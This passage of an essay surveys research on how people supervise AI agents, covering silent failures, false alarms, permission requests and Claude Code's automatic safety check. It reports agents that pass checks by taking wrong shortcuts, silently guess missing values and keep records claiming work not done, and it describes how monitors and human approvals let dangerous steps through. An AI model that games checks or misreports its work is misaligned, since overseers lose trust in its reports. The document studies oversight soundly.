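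Rare failures can still be noticeable if they cluster, for example after a faulty update. Suppose an agent prepares 50 invoice payments a week and makes ten errors in 20 weeks, a failure rate of 1%. Each week the bookkeeper checks five payments at random before releasing the batch, and if she finds an error she checks the rest. Suppose also that she recognises every error she looks at. If the errors fall in ten different weeks, she has a 10% chance of finding each one and can expect to stop one of the ten. If they all fall in the same week, she has a 69% chance of finding at least one in her sample and can expect to stop about seven.

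She makes roughly the same number of checks in both cases, about 145 if the errors are spread out and 131 if they are clustered. But she gets this benefit only if she is still taking her weekly sample when the bad week comes, possibly after months of finding nothing wrong.

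## Obvious failures and silent failures

That calculation assumed that the bookkeeper recognises every wrong payment she looks at. In practice, some failures are much easier to recognise than others. Failures that users notice can change their opinion of the agent more than they should, and users count the ones they miss as successes.

### Trust after a visible mistake

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look at slides of terrain and decide, with the help of an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve the trust. Explaining an agent's mistakes may therefore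 encourage users to keep using it whether or not it is reliable.

The best-known experiments on this reaction concern forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. In three studies, people used application files to predict how well business students had done, and in two they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts, and people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the airline passengers. Participants then chose whether to bet on the model or on a human, usually themselves. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not.

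Of the people who watched both the model and the human, 83% saw the model do better. Even they bet on the model less often than people who hadn't seen it perform, although in one study that difference was not statistically significant. In the first study, people who had seen neither forecaster perform rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 for those who had watched only the model. People's confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own errors, which were larger than the model's.

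Dietvorst and colleagues call this reaction algorithm aversion. It is not a general dislike of machines, since people who hadn't seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and they say the influential evidence against this came from people who had seen an algorithm err.

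The experiments differ from supervising an agent in two important ways. The model missed a student's true rank by about 23 percentile points on average, so participants saw it err almost every time, whereas an agent's user may see one bad job after 50 good ones. Participants also had to bet entirely on the model or entirely on the human, while a bookkeeper who has lost some confidence in her agent can keep using it and check its work more often.

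### Errors at tasks people find easy

Some mistakes seem to reduce trust more than others. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust* (2006), Madhavan and colleagues had people search for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In another, it erred on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. As the title indicates, failures on easy trials undermined trust. People who see an aid miss an obvious target may well conclude that it can't find hidden ones.

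People also notice errors more easily on easy tasks, unless they learn the right answer every time, so such experiments can confuse the effect of a task being easy with the effect of an error being noticed. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) avoided this problem by telling participants whether the AI had been right. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the school mathematics problems in the study correctly, regardless of how hard people found them. Participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. They apparently assumed that it would struggle where people struggle, which the paper calls human projection.

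Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw how it had done on another problem, and estimated again. A failure lowered their estimate more if people found the failed problem easy, but the effect was modest. Going by the fitted slope, a typical easy failure lowered the estimate about five percentage points more than a typical hard one. For successes, the difference between easy and hard problems was about 13 points.

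The same assumption can lead people to use an AI too much. In a second experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best plan was to give the AI only the hard problems. By the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and a human-like presentation, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages represent about 20 people and nine people, though a larger earlier sample also showed a drop. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

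Dreyfuss and Raux also tested real users' reactions to Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents failed answers from real conversations. Other parents had rated all of these answers useless, but only one group's answers were reasonable misunderstandings of the question. In the researchers' example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install a car seat doesn't help, but a person might have misheard the question that way, whereas advice on the best baby food is much stranger.

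Unreasonable answers reduced people's opinion of Dewey's performance by 80% more than reasonable answers did, and their trust by 75% more. When people were offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of the group with unreasonable answers chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the group with reasonable answers. Only about six people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

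For a supervisor, an off-topic answer is less dangerous than a wrong answer that stays on topic. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once that something has gone wrong. A wrong answer about car seats is more likely to pass a quick check, yet it reduces trust in the system less.

### Paying to use a tool that errs

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to reduce people's use of an AI tool more than errors on hard ones, but they did not find this effect. Their 577 participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on either the simplest or the most complex one, three or five diagrams.

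Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best to bid exactly what they think using the tool is worth. Someone who believes the tool will succeed 90% of the time should bid $0.45, if they don't mind the risk.

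| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that would match the tool's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors reduced bids by only six cents, when the tool's record would justify a drop of 20. Bids were also low after a single failure, as if people gave the tool little more than an even chance of succeeding. But people had to write the tool's instructions, so they may have doubted their own instructions, and some people dislike gambling at any odds.

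Average bids were $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard error was about one cent, so the results are compatible with no difference or with one of about three cents, which is as much as two additional failures lowered bids. The team had designed the study to detect a difference of about five cents.

The disagreement with earlier work is probably due partly to differences in what the studies measured. In the same experiment, participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be did fall significantly more after easy-task errors. Madhavan's result concerns trust, and the mathematics experiment measured beliefs. An easy-task error may lower a user's opinion of a tool without changing what the user will pay for it, at least when there is money to earn.

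People in the diagram study also had more information about the tool's reliability. They saw ten results and then a summary that included the percentage of errors, while each participant in the mathematics experiment saw a single result before revising an estimate. Someone who knows that a tool failed three times in ten has less need to guess its ability from the kind of problem it failed on. Averaging the bids may also have hidden a reaction. The later diagrams included both simple and complex ones, and a person who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for the complex ones, so the two changes could cancel out in the average.

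Anthis and colleagues propose a different explanation that separates alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well the tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people know what it can do. In the experiment, failures on simple diagrams went against participants' expectations, but participants could see that pattern about as easily as the opposite one. If clarity matters more than alignment, the two groups should bid about the same.

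The experiment can't confirm this account because it did not vary clarity. The researchers suggest a test in which failures depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a diagram's label, or occur at random. They expect such failures to reduce use more than a surprising but obvious pattern would.

An exploratory result gives some support to the idea that expectations matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy-task errors bid less than those who saw five hard-task errors. People who read or watched more about AI showed no such difference. They may already have heard that AI can fail at simple things. If so, the effect of easy-task errors should weaken as the public gets used to AI.

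### Code that passes its checks

In all of these experiments, the researchers told people about the errors or made them easy to see. *Looks Fine to Me* followed the interviews described earlier with a controlled experiment that tested what happens when nobody points out a failure. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each round of three tasks, the agent's first version was correct once, contained a silent defect once and failed visibly once. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

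In every task, the code had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions. Code with a silent defect passed, but code with a visible failure did not, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, which is unsurprising because they couldn't submit the code until it passed.

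Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. In the hardest case, a program for merging overlapping class times also merged classes that ran back to back. Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect.

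Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code worked. After 34 of the 43 tasks in which a defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 for the task with the 8% success rate, not much below the 4.50 for the task with the 75% rate.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others, so a manager could not use such ratings to tell a careful employee from a careless one.

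Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. People who often delegated work to an AI agent were no better at catching its mistakes, perhaps because they could not learn from silent failures they had not noticed.

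### Checking the wrong thing

Most participants who missed a defect had checked the code in some way. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks. The researchers classified what each person did, which shows where supervision failed in the 43 cases where a defect remained.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
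| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't realise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

General checking included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. Such checks take time and feel like supervision, but they had little chance of exposing these defects. One participant did better by noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated capital and lowercase letters alike. The program failed when the participant tested this.

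One of the tasks closely resembles the bookkeeper's problem. The agent had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but its program ignored refunds. Testing the program with an ordinary charge or a cancelled one would not reveal the error. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Similarly, the bookkeeper would not learn how her agent handles credit notes by checking ten ordinary invoices.

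This complicates the rule that checking is worthwhile when the loss it prevents outweighs the resources it uses. The chance that a check catches a failure depends on how well the check suits that failure, as well as on effort. A user who runs the same routine check every week may catch nearly all of one kind of error and none of another.

The lab setting probably both lowered and raised the detection rate. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would have deserved more care. But the agent's first version was wrong on two tasks in three, far more often than most people would tolerate at work, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. Silent defects from an agent that is right 98% of the time may well be harder to catch than these.

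### How long a warning lasts

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed, including any defects they had missed. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They went beyond the required checks about as often as before, in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second. But they were better at recognising a defect when they came across it, and possibly better at choosing what to test. Their average confidence hardly changed.

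Telling people about silent failures may therefore be useful training. But every participant got this feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

A visible failure on its own had less effect. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those after it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure.

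Timing may matter more. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. (The two groups add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, but the paper's figure is 40%, so the researchers seem to have counted one case differently.)

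If a single success can restore carelessness, visible failures offer little protection against silent ones. But only six people had the correct task in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey that the failures of a fault-diagnosis aid affected trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. The older adults and careful younger ones in Sanchez's vehicle experiment also stayed cautious for longer. Even if one success isn't enough to restore carelessness, an agent's user will usually see many between failures.

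### Blaming the wrong faults

How far unnoticed failures inflate an agent's apparent reliability depends on how many of its failures are silent. If *v* is the rate of visible failures, *s* the rate of silent ones and *d* the chance that the user notices a silent one, then

apparent failure rate = *v* + *s* × *d*

while the true rate is *v* + *s*. In the coding experiment, the agent's first version was wrong on two-thirds of the tasks. Participants recognised fewer than half of the silent defects, so to them it would have seemed wrong on about half. More experience doesn't remove this error. A user who learns by the delta rule, for example, will settle around the apparent rate however many jobs the agent does.

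The error also affects which agent a user prefers. Suppose a firm tries two agents on 1,000 invoices each, and both get 40 wrong. When it can't process an invoice, Agent A usually stops with an error message, while Agent B usually guesses and makes a wrong payment. The firm's bookkeeper notices every error message and one in five of the wrong payments. Each failure she notices costs £2 of her time to fix, and each one she misses costs £100.

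| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 35 | 5 |
| Wrong payments | 5 | 35 |
| True reliability | 96% | 96% |
| Failures noticed | 36 | 12 |
| Apparent reliability | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Cost of failures | £472 | £2,824 |

To the bookkeeper, Agent A seems to fail three times as often as Agent B, so she would probably choose B, which costs the firm six times as much. If she complained about A's error messages and its developer made it guess instead, the change would look like an improvement to her.

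Inattention could also sustain itself, as in the flight simulation. If she checked less and noticed only one in 20 wrong payments, B's apparent reliability would rise to 99.3%.

Silent failures that come to light later may also mislead the bookkeeper. A supplier will complain about being paid too little but may not mention being paid too much. She might conclude from the complaints that her agent tends to underpay and start looking for that, while the overpayments continue.

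She could get a fairer picture by picking payments at random and checking each one against its invoice and the supplier's account, even if nothing looked wrong. If she checked 100 of Agent B's payments this way, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one was wrong. The checks would help only if she could recognise an error when she saw it, which some people in the coding experiment could not do.

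## False alarms, approval requests and the daily supervision of agents

Checking payments at random takes time because the bookkeeper doesn't know where to look. An alarm is meant to show her. If her agent stopped to warn her about every wrong payment and no others, she could act on each warning and do other work in between.

An alarm can fail by going off when nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm, or by not going off when there is a problem, which is a miss. Designers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other, because an alarm that needs less evidence to go off catches more problems but also goes off more often when nothing is wrong.

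Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds. Reliance, in his narrower sense of the word, is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. People comply with it if they leave the building when it goes off, and rely on it if they stay inside when it doesn't.

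In theory, how people respond to alarms should be independent of how they respond to silence. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that people should act on an alarm according to how often alarms are real, and rely on silence according to how often it is safe to do so. Someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast has reason to doubt the next alarm, but no reason to distrust the detector's silence.

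### Which errors damage which behaviour

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In half the trials, the gauge left its safe range and they had to press a key. A quarter of the students worked without help, and the rest had a voice alert. The alert was always right for one group, gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure for another, and missed 32 failures but never gave a false alarm for the last. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

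Alerts that missed failures caused only the harm that theory predicts. Students with these alerts kept looking at the gauge, and their joystick control suffered. But when the alert did sound, they responded as quickly as students with the perfect alert, in about 0.4 seconds.

False alarms affected both how students responded to the alert and how they worked while it was silent. Students who had false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to a real one, probably because they checked the gauge first. Their joystick control was also poor while the alert was silent, even though silence always meant a normal reading in their group and they could have ignored the gauge. They were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alert.

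Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may do more harm than misses because they are more noticeable. A false alarm is obvious as soon as someone looks at the gauge, while people may not notice a miss until the trial ends, if at all. People may then decide that the whole system is poor, without distinguishing between its errors.

Two later experiments made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, with different results. Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 students look for a digit in blurred images, a task like screening luggage. Students saw a red or green cue before each image and learned after each answer whether they were right. Green cues were correct 90% of the time in two of the groups. The group whose red cues were 95% correct relied on the green cues, while the group whose red cues were 75% correct ignored them. The accuracy of green cues did not affect how students responded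 to red ones. False alarms (wrong red cues) therefore did wider damage than misses (wrong green cues), even though both were equally noticeable.

*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) found that false alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts. The study's 68 participants monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. According to Yamani, who worked on the study, the aid was either perfect or 70% reliable, and some of the unreliable versions were prone to false alarms and others to misses. People acted on warnings less often when the aid was prone to false alarms, and relied on the absence of a warning less often when it was prone to misses.

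This result is close to what Meyer's distinction predicts. However, it comes from comparing the two faulty aids with each other, so false alarms may still have reduced reliance on silence somewhat. The experiments consistently show that false alarms make people doubt alarms, but their results conflict on whether false alarms also make people doubt silence.

The two groups trusted their error-prone aids about equally, so a trust survey would not have shown that one group was slower to believe the aid's warnings, while the other was slower to believe that nothing was wrong when the aid gave no warning.

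Yamani acknowledges that error rates of around 30% are unrealistically high. When errors are rarer, false alarms and misses may differ more in how they affect people, because a user may never discover a rare miss.

When someone runs several agents, one agent's errors may also affect how they treat another. In Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants supervised two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable.

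### A permission request as an alarm

An agent's request for permission works like an alarm. A request before a harmless step is like a false alarm, and a harmful step taken without asking is like a miss. An agent that asks before every step has no misses, but if one step in 1,000 is harmful, 999 of every 1,000 requests are false alarms.

A filter can reduce the number of requests by picking out steps that look dangerous. The share of requests that matter is then

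*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of steps that are harmful, *h* is the share of harmful steps that trigger a request, and *f* is the share of harmless steps that do.

Anthropic has published detection and false alarm rates for the automatic check in Claude Code. A fast filter flags suspicious steps, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. In tests, the fast filter alone flagged 93.4% of dangerous steps and 8.5% of harmless ones. The two stages together flagged 83% and 0.4%.

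The table applies these rates to 10,000 steps, ten of them harmful. It assumes that every flagged step goes to the user, who takes ten seconds to read each request. (The real system blocks the step instead, and the agent usually looks for a safer route.)

| Rule | Requests | Share that matter | Harmful steps with no request | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every step | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 28 hours |
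| Fast filter only | 858 | 1.1% | 0.7 | 2.4 hours |
| Both stages | 48 | 17% | 1.7 | 8 minutes |

By the checking threshold, if the user recognised every harmful step, reading a request for approval of every step would be worth the time as long as each harmful step would set the user back more than 2.8 hours. A deleted database would set them back far more. This calculation assumes that the user reads the 9,000th request as carefully as the first.

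The figure of 1.7 missed steps is rough. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous steps to test, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

A simpler rule would be for the agent to ask only before steps that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the user would get about 80 requests in 10,000 steps. Most would still be routine, since people generally want their emails sent. The rule would also miss harmful steps that could be reversed but that nobody notices in time.

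### Where the comparison with alarms fails

An alarm means something seems wrong, whereas a permission request may mean only that the agent is about to run a certain type of command. Someone who gets 999 harmless requests has not seen the agent make 999 mistakes, and may pay less attention because they conclude that it is careful.

A user can ignore an alarm and carry on working, but an agent stays stopped until the user answers its approval request, and the quickest way to restart the work is to approve. A user with too many requests therefore has an incentive to answer faster without checking anything, whereas the students who had false alarms in the joystick experiment slowed down to check the gauge.

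Harm is also harder to define for an agent than for a gauge. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The same deletion would have been correct for a user who meant both. A supervisor therefore has to compare each approval request with their own intention, which no display can show.

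The experiments also gave people much more practice at catching problems than users of agents get. Half of the trials in the joystick study contained a failure, whereas a user may approve an agent's requests for months without seeing a harmful one.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate in August 2026, compared with 93% in an earlier article. The rise could mean that people became less careful, or that the agent improved and made fewer requests worth rejecting. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only harmful requests would still approve 99.9% of all requests.

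To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced only the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session.

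At the testers' overall rate, a user who had to approve all 10,000 steps in the earlier example would stop one or two of the ten harmful ones. A user who got only the 48 filtered requests would do better even if they caught only one in five of the harmful steps among them.

People also added little to the automatic check. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the automatic check alone.

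The test probably makes human review look worse than it is on important work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command would not have harmed anything of theirs. People guarding their own projects might read more carefully. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which testers remained, since those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The company was also making a case for its own product. Still, modest changes in motivation would not close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

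Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Serious harm of this kind appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the test, because people chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different work. Because all the sessions had been flagged, neither percentage is the rate of harm in ordinary use.

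Many users had found ways to avoid the requests before the company changed the default. By June 2026, about half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that people had not switched off.

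An automatic check spares the user from responding to constant alarms, but the user then has to trust that no alarm means no danger. Anthropic examined the dangerous steps that the check let through and found that it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant, but they never see an approval request. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

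### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Experienced users of Claude Code approve more of its work automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn is the period between the agent starting work and stopping, and Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Automatic approval may rise with experience partly because people discover the setting.

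These figures could mean that experienced users have learned where the agent goes wrong and focus their attention there. They could also mean that these users have stopped checking most of what it does and interrupt only when a problem is too obvious to ignore.

The number of interruptions can't distinguish between these accounts. Suppose ten turns in every 100 go wrong. One user interrupts nine turns, eight of which are going wrong, and so catches 80% of the problems. Another also interrupts nine, but only two are going wrong, and the other seven are slow or no longer needed. Both users have an interruption rate of 9%.

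Users can interrupt an agent more often and still supervise it less well. If new users give the agent easy jobs and six turns in 100 go wrong, five interruptions can catch up to 83% of the problems. If experienced users give it harder jobs and 15 turns in 100 go wrong, nine interruptions can catch only up to 60%.

The reasons for interrupting give some support to the more favourable account. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller shares came from users who had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Users were therefore often correcting the agent, but clearly so in no more than about a third of interruptions. A language model sorted the reasons, and the published breakdown doesn't compare new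 users with experienced ones.

New users may also correct the agent in ways the interruption rate doesn't count. Someone who approves every step can reject a bad one before it starts, so they have less need to interrupt. Some of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% may come from users making the same corrections later, after the agent has begun to act.

Usage logs like these show what very large numbers of people do in their real work. To show whether those people supervise well, the logs would also need to record which turns went wrong, including those that nobody interrupted.

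### How developers say they check

In July and August 2025, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used coding agents daily, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). The researchers found that much of the work of supervision happens before the agent starts. Developers wrote standing instructions, blocked certain actions, drafted plans with the agent and divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately.

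The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Because the jobs were small and quick, most preferred to review the result. Those who did look in noticed rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent halfway through rarely worked, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing the result was the most common form of supervision, but the developers found it hard because there was a lot of code and they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. Each time they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

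Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to judge its work.

Developers who take the second shortcut are relying on silence. They treat a failed test as an alarm and assume that all is well when they see none. This works only as far as the tests cover what matters. In the silent-defect experiment, every faulty program had passed its required checks. One of the developers thought people could stop reading an agent's code altogether, but only if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured everything the product was supposed to do.

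The last shortcut removes checking where the user is least able to notice an error. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking they "looked legit". Another gave the same instructions to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents that misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way will also agree.

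People checked more when the stakes were higher, as the checking threshold implies they should. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were fairly experienced with agents. A sample like this can show how people supervise agents and why, but not how common each shortcut is or how many errors it lets through. The jobs were also small. Agents now often take on much longer ones, and reviewing those only at the end gives an early mistake more time to spread.

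### Finding errors in an agent's record

Agents that use a web browser usually leave a record of their steps, with explanations and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could use such records to find mistakes. They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

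In the first study, participants ran several jobs at once. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

An agent's record can also be wrong. One participant asked for extra items with a pizza, and the record listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

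The second study compared ways of summarising a finished job. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order, while a checklist showed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist. The jobs differed between the two formats, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

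Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. It had visited a sensible website and followed sensible steps, but made a mistake in carrying out one of them. A good plan can therefore reassure people about work they haven't checked, and the developers' first shortcut carries the same risk.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Every participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

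| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when a wrong answer was accepted (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but the detailed results imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Correct judgements rose slightly, from 35 to 37, because people mistakenly rejected two fewer correct answers.

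People who missed an error were also more confident with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that its green tick marks may have contributed. A tick meant only that a requirement had been met according to the agent's record. That record could be false, in which case the display showed an unmet requirement as met.

Because the researchers knew which answers were wrong, they could measure how often people caught errors, which can't be measured from usage logs or interviews. But 12 people is a small group, and the plausible effects on accuracy range from moderate harm to a large benefit. Also, half of the answers were wrong, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

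### Right answers from wrong methods

In all of these studies, a careful enough check of the result could in principle have revealed the error. That is not always possible. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026), working with the research institute Data & Society, observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents did routine research tasks. (Passi also took part in the Microsoft interviews, so the two projects are not fully independent.)

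In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating averages for each fly and then averaging those across the group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result fell within the laboratory's margin of error and passed the automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

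The same method would have given a wrong result for a less typical fly. Someone who checked only the answers would have counted this run as evidence that the agent could do the job, and would have had no warning that the next run might fail. The bookkeeper could be misled in the same way if her agent matched payments to suppliers by amount alone, because every match would be correct until two suppliers charged the same sum.

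However, reviewing an agent's steps is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button or a request for approval is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

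The laboratory's lead researcher used a quicker check for another task, in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. He looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong before the labelling began. He could see this at a glance because he knew how flies walk, and he did not have to rely on the agent's account of its work.

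Even that check could miss an error. The analysis used two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. If an agent overlooked the difference, every label would be off by one video frame, but the program would run without an error message and the legs on the plot would still alternate.

Fieldwork like this can show in detail how a failure gets past a check, but not how often that happens. The scientists were also better placed than most users to find such failures, because testing the agents was their job and they had reason to inspect a result that had already passed.

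## Making failures easier to anticipate

The lead researcher in the fruit-fly laboratory could check a plot at a glance because he knew what a wrong one would look like. Most users need help knowing where to look. Developers can help by making an agent's failures follow a pattern people can learn, warning users about risky situations and doubtful results, or having the agent hand back tasks it will probably get wrong.

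### Patterns simple enough to learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an assembly-line game to test whether people can learn when an AI makes mistakes. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective, and the player could accept the recommendation or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right.

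The researchers chose the correct labels at random, so players could not learn to work them out by inspecting the objects. Players could earn money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong. In the simplest versions, Marvin's errors followed a single rule, such as failing on every red square and nothing else. In others, they followed two rules, such as failing on red squares and on small circles.

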